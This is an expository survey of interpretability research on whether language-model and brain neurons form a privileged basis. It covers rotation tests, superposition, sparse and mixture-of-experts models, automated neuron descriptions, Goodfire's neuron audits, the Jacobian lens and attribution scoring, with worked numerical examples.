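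Even for MLP neurons, the argument explains why features might line up with the axes but doesn't show that they do. A nonlinearity can single out axes only where it changes the activations. Cells A and B, which both responded to value and choice, had only positive rates, so ReLU would leave them unchanged. A layer of rectified neurons could therefore represent value and choice along rotated axes, as those cells did, and the next layer could easily read both.

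### Comparing neurons with random directions

Whether features line up with neurons is therefore an empirical question. The usual test applies some measure, such as how well a unit matches a human concept, to both the neurons and random directions. A stricter version rotates the whole layer and scores every axis of the rotated copy. Rotation preserves the information and the distances between points, so any difference in score must come from the choice of axes.

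Early results conflicted. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons in image models seemed as meaningful as single neurons. Bau and colleagues (2017) gradually rotated the axes of a layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, away from the neurons and found that the number of interpretable units fell. Szegedy's group judged whether the images that most strongly activated a combination of neurons had something in common, whereas Bau's group scored how well each unit's activity matched predefined concepts. Szegedy's method can make many combinations seem coherent because it considers only the strongest examples.

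Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three image models to see whether the nonlinearity gave neurons their advantage. In a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows the layer they examined, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. When they trained a version without that ReLU, rotation no longer reduced the number. In ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased it. This is good evidence that the advantage of neurons depends on the nonlinearity. However, the models without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, which left less room for rotation to reduce the number.

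### The residual stream of language models

The residual stream is an interesting place to run the test because the rotation argument predicts no difference there. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran it on 12 language models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They recorded each model's residual stream while it processed a set of sentences or words, and compared it with three kinds of target:

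- the residual stream of another model
- brain scans of people reading the same sentences
- linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is

For every unit in the target, they found the model coordinate that correlated with it most strongly, then measured that correlation again on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's axes.

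The average correlation between Pythia-160M, one of the smaller models, and the others was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. Rotation also reduced the match with brain activity, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the match fell for every model in both. The match with linguistic features generally fell too, although a few models were exceptions on some features.

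The researchers also searched for the best possible rotation, which matched the target better than the original axes for every model and target. The margin was wide except for the brain data. The researchers therefore call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning that the axes are not arbitrary but are far from the best coordinates available. When they trained a linear readout for a linguistic feature, its weights were also more concentrated on a few coordinates with the original axes than after a random rotation.

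The advantage of the original axes seems to come mostly from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the growth came after the first 60 billion tokens. De Varda and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm, Adam, is the cause, as Anthropic researchers did in an earlier paper. They suggest that a coordinate of the residual stream could inherit the tuning of a few MLP neurons if it receives most of its input from them.

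A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variance, so these results offer little support for explaining the residual stream one coordinate at a time. They also don't cover MLP neurons, which the AI company Goodfire has separately compared with random directions. The study does show that a unit can be polysemantic and still be better than a random direction, so finding that neurons respond to several things is not enough to show that the neuron basis is arbitrary.

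### The same test in cortex

The rotation argument has a counterpart in the brain, since a cell fires only when its own input is strong enough and its rate can't fall below zero. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for privileged axes in several brain systems and in networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs, and between a brain system and a network trained on the same sense. If the axes were arbitrary, two brains could share the same population geometry while their individual units had unrelated tuning. The privileged axes also required fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring than the alternatives.

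De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes in sensory cortex and image networks are much closer to the best possible rotation than those in language models. One explanation they offer is that processing language requires the same activity to carry grammar, word meaning and context at once.

Some of this evidence comes from brain scans, which measure voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of cells. Consistent voxels show that similarly tuned tissue clusters in similar ways across people, but they don't show that the single cell is the right unit.

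*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also develop neurons selective for particular categories, although those categories have no special significance for them. So the biological importance of faces or food can't be the whole reason for privileged axes. The paper proposes that nonlinear activation functions, which break the symmetry between rotations, make such axes useful for the task.

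### Three features in two dimensions

The main theoretical argument against neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the standard model, in which the activity is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To fit three features into two dimensions, we can space their directions evenly around a circle:

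feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activity with the feature's direction and apply ReLU. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the results are:

| Active features | Activity | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
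| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is perfect when one feature is active, because the overlap between directions produces only negative numbers, which ReLU removes. When two features are active, each appears at half its value, and when three are active, they cancel out.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. The squared error of the readout, summed over the three features, then averages 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If features 1 and 2 instead get an axis each, and feature 3 is dropped and always guessed at its average, the error is *p*(1 − *p*). When each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.00015 and dropping a feature gives 0.0099, about 65 times as much. When each is active half the time, sharing gives 0.56 and dropping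 a feature only 0.25. The two errors are equal when *p* is one third. Superposition is therefore better when features are sparse, and most of the things a text could be about are absent from any given passage.

How well features can be recovered also depends on the type of readout. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension. A readout with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly if they are sparse enough, but any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

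Neuron-level analysis is difficult here because each coordinate responds to more than one feature. The first coordinate is 1 when only feature 1 is active and −0.5 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is. The second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. Rotating the axes changes these numbers, but three features can't each have their own axis when there are only two. So if a layer has many more features than neurons, most of its neurons have to be polysemantic, and so do the axes of any rotated basis.

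Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that this happens when the features' directions are at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, as in cells A and B. A better set of axes would separate those features, but under superposition one needs more directions than there are axes, which is what sparse autoencoders try to learn.

The example also concerns storing features, whereas MLP neurons have to compute them. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. This fits Linsefors' doubts about superposition among MLP neurons. Each MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B also has more room than the residual stream, with three and a half times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. However, the theorem applies to specially constructed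 tasks, and nobody knows how many features a real layer has to represent.

A neuron may also be too large a unit. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compared the weights of MLP neurons with the vectors for each token in the model's vocabulary. Neurons with one coherent meaning tend to match a few tokens very strongly and most others hardly at all. The researchers searched for rotations of a neuron's weights that made this pattern as strong as possible, and used them to split single neurons into several interpretable directions. Removing one direction selectively disabled the neuron's response to some inputs, or its promotion of a particular concept. This is compatible with neurons being a privileged basis, but a single neuron can need more than one label.

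### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Superposition and mixed selectivity both involve neurons that respond to several things, and de Varda and colleagues call mixed selectivity the biological counterpart of polysemanticity. But experimenters observe mixed selectivity directly, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about why a network's neurons respond as they do.

The usual explanations also differ in how dimensions are used. Superposition packs many features into few dimensions, which causes interference between them, whereas nonlinear mixed selectivity uses extra dimensions, like the one that cell K added, so that a simple readout can make more distinctions. Linear mixing need not cause interference either, since the directions for value and choice in cells A and B were at right angles.

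The three-feature example depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time. Sparsity doesn't matter in a decision experiment, where the variables are always present because every trial has an offer value and ends in a choice.

Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex is not evidence that the cortex uses superposition. An experiment that records 200 cells and varies three task variables can't show more features than dimensions, however mixed the responses are. The cortex might still use superposition for the thousands of things an animal can recognise, but testing this would require varying far more than three of them.

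### Models that activate only some of their neurons

Researchers have found that several properties of a network are associated with cleaner neurons. One is a mixture-of-experts design, which many large language models now use. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of a single large one, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert's neurons therefore process only the tokens sent to that expert.

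Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared such models with ordinary dense ones, 12 in all, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech, programming languages and pieces of LaTeX code. For each concept, they trained probes on only the *k* neurons that best distinguished examples of it from other text, with *k* ranging from 1 to 64. If a concept has its own neuron, a probe with *k* = 1 should do nearly as well as a larger one. They scored the probes with F1, which is 1 when a probe has no misses or false alarms.

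Probes on experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while those on dense models usually needed several. Size alone did not explain the gap, since OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to have cleaner neurons. For example, Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, scored lower than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%.

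The comparison may exaggerate the difference. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances to produce a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it. If 95% of those tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that labeled every token positive would have an F1 score of 0.97. The router's choice of tokens could therefore account for part of the neurons' apparent selectivity.

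### Neurons that recur across models

If a network's features lay along arbitrary directions, we would not expect a second, separately trained network to develop the same neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for MLP neurons that do recur across networks, which they call Rosetta Neurons. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through two language models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. Pairs of untrained networks produced very few matches, so the procedure alone doesn't account for the matches between trained networks.

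In models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of recurring neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The smallest models had about 40,000 neurons and the largest about 2 million, or 50 times as many. With an exponent of 0.6, the largest models would have about ten times as many recurring neurons as the smallest (50^0.6 ≈ 10.5), but the recurring share of their neurons would be only about a fifth as large. Image models followed a similar pattern.

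The recurring neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which a limited number of neurons are allocated among features. Each of the most useful features has its own neuron, which makes it easy to match across networks. The other features share neurons in combinations that differ from one network to the next. As a network grows, more features have their own neuron, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster.

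The falling share of matched neurons doesn't necessarily mean that a smaller share of neurons is interpretable. A neuron can have a clear meaning that is split between two neurons in the other model, and a larger model has more near-duplicate neurons, which can prevent a mutual match. To test how far neurons recur across image models, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small classifier to the late layers of another through a connection that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At all but one of the layers they tried, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy. With an unrestricted linear connection it lost almost no accuracy, so neurons account for much of what the two networks shared, but not all of it.

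### Training with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to produce clean neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

A tight limit on a network's connections gives even the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotation destroys sparsity. A neuron that reads only the first of two coordinates has the weights (1, 0). After a 37-degree rotation its weights are (0.8, 0.6), so it needs two connections instead of one. The limit therefore strongly favors keeping each concept on as few coordinates as possible.

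The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. Removing the small circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

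Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. The results therefore show that training can align features with neurons, but not that ordinary training does so.

The pruned circuits can also be unfaithful to the model they come from. Researchers who repeated the work with small models trained on children's stories again found smaller circuits in most cases. They then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. They still found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, though the model had never learned such a rule. Some units also had different roles in the pruned circuit and in the full model. In another task, the full model chose the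 correct pronoun 81% of the time when a sentence contained two names of the same gender, but many pruned circuits nearly always got it wrong.

The replication mostly replaced removed units with zero instead of their average, which produced smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits. Its criticism applies to the pruning, not to training with few weights. At least one of the original circuits has passed a test on the full model. That circuit counts open brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake.

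## Describing a language model's neurons one at a time

A neuroscientist chooses a variable, such as the strength of a motion signal, before plotting a neuron's tuning curve. Interpretability researchers usually start with the neuron instead. They run a lot of text through the model and look for what the passages that activate the neuron have in common. They then write a verbal description, such as "mentions of the Titanic", and test how well it predicts the neuron's activity on new text.

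### From top passages to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a large collection of passages through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Collect the passages with the largest activations.
3. Have a person or a language model read them and write a description.
4. Give a second model the description, but not the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token of some new passages.
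5. Compare the predictions with the real activations, for example by their correlation.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 6, and the second model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.79, which looks good even though the description doesn't cover one of the two tokens that activate the neuron.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a method closer to a tuning curve, which starts with a named concept and identifies the neurons that respond to it. The paper divides any such reading into the stimuli (the inputs shown to the model) and the arithmetic that turns the activations into one statement per neuron. Averaging over many prompts removes what any single prompt adds, much as averaging over trials removes noise. For the concept of a for loop in computer code, the stimuli would include loops, the word "for" where it doesn't start a loop, and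 ordinary code. If a neuron's average activation is 6 on the loops, 5 on the word elsewhere and 1 on ordinary code, it mostly responds to the word. Testing only the loops and ordinary code would have made it look like a loop neuron.

### Choices that change the description

The top passages are a small and unusual sample of a neuron's activity. Suppose its activation is 10 on one token in 10,000 and 1 on one token in ten. The weak activations then make up 99% of the total, but none appear among the top passages. One remedy is to collect examples at several levels of activation, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does for 20 randomly chosen neurons. Ablation is still needed to test whether the weak activations matter to the model.

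The sign of the activation matters too. Cammarata calls each sign a pole of the neuron, and Arora and colleagues describe the two signs separately. An analyst who looked only at positive activations would miss the "John" neuron's negative activations, which are the useful ones.

A description can also cover the neuron's input, its output or both. *Sparse Transformer* compares a neuron's input weights with the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model, and its output weights with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The first comparison suggests what the neuron detects, and the second suggests what it promotes. These can differ a lot, so a description based only on input can miss the output. For example, the automated description of the "John" neuron, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

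These choices partly explain why researchers disagree about how many neurons have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use. Depending on the criterion, a unit must fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or resist being split into smaller components. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, the "John" neuron seems to play a single causal role even though the inputs it fires on don't seem to form a coherent set.

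### Early failures

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed that a neuron's description can depend on the dataset used to produce it. They studied BERT, an early language model, and looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. Within one dataset, these sentences often seemed to share a simple concept, but in another dataset the same neuron's top sentences shared a different one. Each dataset covers only a small part of possible English, so a concept that fits its top sentences may not fit what activates the neuron in other text. Weighted combinations of neurons had the same problem, so it isn't specific to individual neurons.

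Bills and colleagues automated the procedure at OpenAI in 2023. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how they had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model, then grouped the explanations and had GPT-4 label each group. The explanations scored poorly, and Cammarata, who started the project, reports that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Also in 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

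A low score doesn't show which part of the procedure failed. The neuron may have no simple description, the model that wrote the description may have failed to find it, or the model that made the predictions may have misapplied the description. Many researchers turned to the features learned by sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adapted automated description to those features and introduced five new ways to score the descriptions.

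Neuron descriptions also improved. A later pipeline described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its descriptions scored slightly better on average than human-written descriptions of a subset of the neurons (0.61 against 0.55). By November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its users.

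### Recursive generalization

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. He thinks most neurons with several unrelated meanings come from what he calls recursive generalization, rather than from superposition, which was the leading explanation. In recursive generalization, a neuron acquires new meanings that grow out of its existing ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An analyst who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

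The two explanations make different predictions about training. Under superposition, a network could combine unrelated concepts in many almost equally good ways, so knowing that two concepts share a neuron would reveal very little. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning should be close to one the neuron already had. Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1, an older image classifier, and following its hardest-to-interpret neurons as they developed. He found that they added concepts close to their existing ones.

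His strongest evidence also comes from this classifier. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, while keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, these changes should not have fixed it. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

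Cammarata also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which introduced many researchers to the idea of superposition. The network appeared to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons, storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no other published example.

An older image classifier, AlexNet, provides evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with principal components, the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. The principal components explained the network more completely and were easier for people to understand. The paper attributes this to AlexNet's distributed representations. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that AlexNet's neurons are more interpretable than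 randomly rotated axes, since neurons can be better than random directions but worse than well-chosen ones. It doesn't test Cammarata's claim about modern networks, because AlexNet lacks the later improvements he considers decisive.

Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 1.6 million MLP neurons. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. The remaining 2% to 4%, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

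He acknowledges that the figures depend on where the auditor sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The audit can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to be predictions that "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

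Recursive generalization also makes it easier to judge two meanings related, because a patient reader can link almost any two concepts through a chain of associations. A suitable control would pair passages from different neurons and count how often the same auditor found a connection. If the auditor found one in half the pairs, the 90% would mean much less. Evidence from training is harder to dismiss, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order during training.

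The essay is presented as informal and as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire, where Cammarata works, has a commercial interest in its conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Independent tests would therefore be valuable. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labeling study of the 90% figure.

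### How few neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues published Goodfire's technical case in November 2026. They first tested how much neuron activity they could remove from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated (7.8%) of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

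This measures sparsity rather than meaning, but it suggests that a description of a neuron can concentrate on its strong activations, because the weak ones together contribute little to ordinary prediction. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. However, average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues restored the model's reasoning with what they call double-negative activations, which implies that removing weak activations had impaired it. In these, the gate and up inputs are presumably both negative. For example, a gate input of −1 and an up input of −2 give an activation of about 0.54, which is small and easily removed.

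The 7.8% also leaves out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8% suggests.

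inneratom-ai then repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and found for each model the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
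| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million.

A falling share means that each neuron is irrelevant to more of the text and so easier to describe, but a rising number makes a full account of one token longer. With a 15-word description for each of 286,000 neurons, the account would be over four million words long. Explaining one output does not require reproducing the model's entire prediction, so the rising number is an argument only against complete neuron-level accounts.

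The comparison is also somewhat stricter for larger models. They predict text better, so their loss is lower and a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. If the smallest model had a loss of 3 and the largest a loss of 2, the permitted rises would be 0.087 and 0.058. This could explain some of the growth in the number of neurons, but probably not a 20-fold increase.

Another objection concerns the test text. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so results on familiar text matter less than results on unusual prompts. The post suggests testing on nonsense, strange tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and sequences whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt.

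An average over ordinary text could easily hide a failure on such prompts. Suppose they make up one passage in 1,000, and removing the weak activations raises the loss on those passages by 29% instead of 2.9%. If the baseline loss is the same for both kinds of text, the average increase would only go from 2.9% to about 2.93%. The sparsity result therefore can't rule out that neurons behave differently on unusual prompts, though the objection doesn't show that they do.

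### Modes of firing

Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron mainly by its computational role, and only secondarily by how similar the texts that activate it are. When a neuron activates strongly, they trace which earlier neurons caused the activation and which later neurons used it, and these connections form a small circuit around the neuron. They then group the circuits from different passages by similarity and call each group a mode. A neuron would therefore have one mode for each distinct computation it takes part in, and two very different passages would share a mode if the neuron had the same inputs and effects in both.

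Of the neurons studied, most had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few important modes. One neuron responded mainly to Colorado but had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Unlike reading top passages, this method doesn't depend on whether a reader can see what two texts have in common. But the number of modes it finds depends on how similar two circuits have to be to count as the same, just as Cammarata's figures depend on what counts as one thing. The method can also miss rare modes. If one strong activation in 1,000 belongs to a second mode, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. This matters little for describing a neuron's usual role, but it matters a good deal to someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

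The choice of model may also favour neuron-by-neuron analysis. inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, they grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items, instead of by router. The neurons looked almost as selective, and much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the result may not hold there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

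Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines in their analysis of neurons' roles. These baselines are essential because a skilled analyst, human or artificial, can find a pattern in almost anything, even in the random networks that Méloux and colleagues warned about. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the grouping method would explain the low number. If they had many more, the neuron axes would explain it.

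One reason to expect a difference is that a random direction adds up small contributions from thousands of neurons, which tends to give its activity a bell-shaped distribution. In a bell curve, the most extreme 7.8% of values contain only about 38% of the squared activity, so strong activations would be a poor guide to the rest. But the AlexNet result shows that outperforming random directions is an easy test to pass.

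### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe each neuron. The agents could run experiments on it as well as read the passages that activate it most strongly. The researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways, and their main results come from three of these tests.

In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles the neuron's subject. In ordinary use, the judge's positive predictions could also be much less reliable if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag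 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

The simulation test is harder and more informative. It ablates the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaces the missing activations with values that the judge model predicts from the description, token by token. In the high-activation range, the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement could undo 8 of them, the simulated values would undo about 5.8. Unlike a correlation, this score measures whether the description captures the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. A large activation on an unimportant token can raise a correlation without affecting those predictions.

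In the third test, agents used each neuron's description to write new text that would activate it. Their text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This partly answers the objection that descriptions fit only the dataset they came from, because the agents had to write text that wasn't in it. The test shows that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but not that it covers everything that does. For example, if a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that mentions only Colorado could pass.

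None of these tests directly settles testingthewaters' concern, because the accuracy and the simulation score could both fall on unusual prompts. The post suggests that, in such cases, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For example, a neuron that detects requests for explosives adds little when the request is plain from the prompt, but would add much more if it fired on a coded request that a reader would miss.

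### What a neuron adds to the model

Shone and Dunlap, also writing in November 2026, started with a neuron's output. A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still do one thing, as the "John" neuron does. It would be more seriously polysemantic if its output vector promoted two unrelated concepts at once.

To read these vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. Comparing a vector directly with the vocabulary works well near the end of a model, but a neuron in an earlier layer also affects the output through all the layers that follow. The J-lens estimates this combined effect. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, it replaces the later layers with a linear approximation, a matrix *J* averaged over many texts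 and positions. The vector for token *t* at that layer is

*v* = *J*ᵀ*u*

where *u* is the vector that the model uses to score *t* at the end. The estimated effect of a neuron on the token's score is then

effect = activation × (*v* · *w*)

where *w* is the neuron's output vector. Suppose that *v* · *w* is −2 for the token "John" and the neuron's activation is −3. The effect is +6, so the neuron promotes "John" even though its output vector points away from it.

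Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and seeing whether the model's output changed as predicted. The finding is compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It suggests that much of this variety is in when a neuron contributes rather than in what it contributes.

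The J-lens has limits that could make neurons look cleaner or messier than they are. It averages over contexts, so it can miss an effect whose direction reverses between them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and propose a version that mostly discards those positions. The lens also describes a neuron in terms of words. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and argue that these concepts sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If a neuron promotes "John" and also adjusts part of that processing, the lens may detect only the first effect.

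Earlier work had suggested that a concept's representation changes as it moves through a model, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and checking whether their effects changed. Their second finding was that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Analysts can therefore often use the same vocabulary to compare neurons from different layers.

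Third, Shone and Dunlap confirmed that the recall of facts, such as who wrote the fourth Gospel, is distributed, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model could reach the answer by several interpretable routes. Although no single neuron explains such an answer, neurons are still useful units for explaining it, as they were for the choice of words after "an".

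The strength of this evidence depends on how strictly one judges "related". For a fact about the Bible, a neuron for Christianity and one for first names both seem relevant, and a generous reader might also accept one for books. A list of related neurons also does not explain how they combine to produce "John" instead of "Luke".

### The objection from population coding

Neither inneratom-ai nor testingthewaters appeals to population coding in cortex, although it suggests two further objections to describing neurons one at a time.

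The first objection is that a description averages over contexts, as a tuning curve averages over trials. A cortical cell's activity averaged over a whole day would be hard to interpret, because the animal would have been asleep for part of the day and solving problems for another part. Tigges and colleagues largely meet this objection by separating a neuron's activity into modes, much as a neuroscientist would sort trials by the animal's state, though their success depends on finding all the important modes.

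Joint activity is a harder problem. Cells G and H together predicted every choice, though neither predicted any alone. If two neurons in a language model worked like this, each could have an accurate, high-scoring description, but both descriptions would omit what the pair computes. Scores for single neurons can't detect the omission, because they test whether a description predicts its neuron rather than whether a set of descriptions predicts the model's behaviour.

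Errors also accumulate when an explanation needs several neurons. If each description correctly predicts whether its neuron is active 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the predictions for a group of six neurons will all be right about 74% of the time. For a group of 100, that falls to 0.6%. Many computations can tolerate a few errors, so these figures exaggerate the problem for behaviours with several backup routes. But when a computation depends on an exact combination of neurons, descriptions that are each accurate could still lead to the wrong prediction.

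## Tracing an output to neurons and groups of neurons

An accurate description of a neuron does not show whether it affected a particular answer. Researchers could find out by removing each neuron in turn, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at every token position, so a 20-token prompt would take more than nine million runs. Attribution methods estimate every neuron's contribution at once, from one or two ordinary runs and one or more backward passes. A backward pass computes gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when an activation changes slightly.

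### Scoring every neuron at once

The simplest score is

score = activation × gradient

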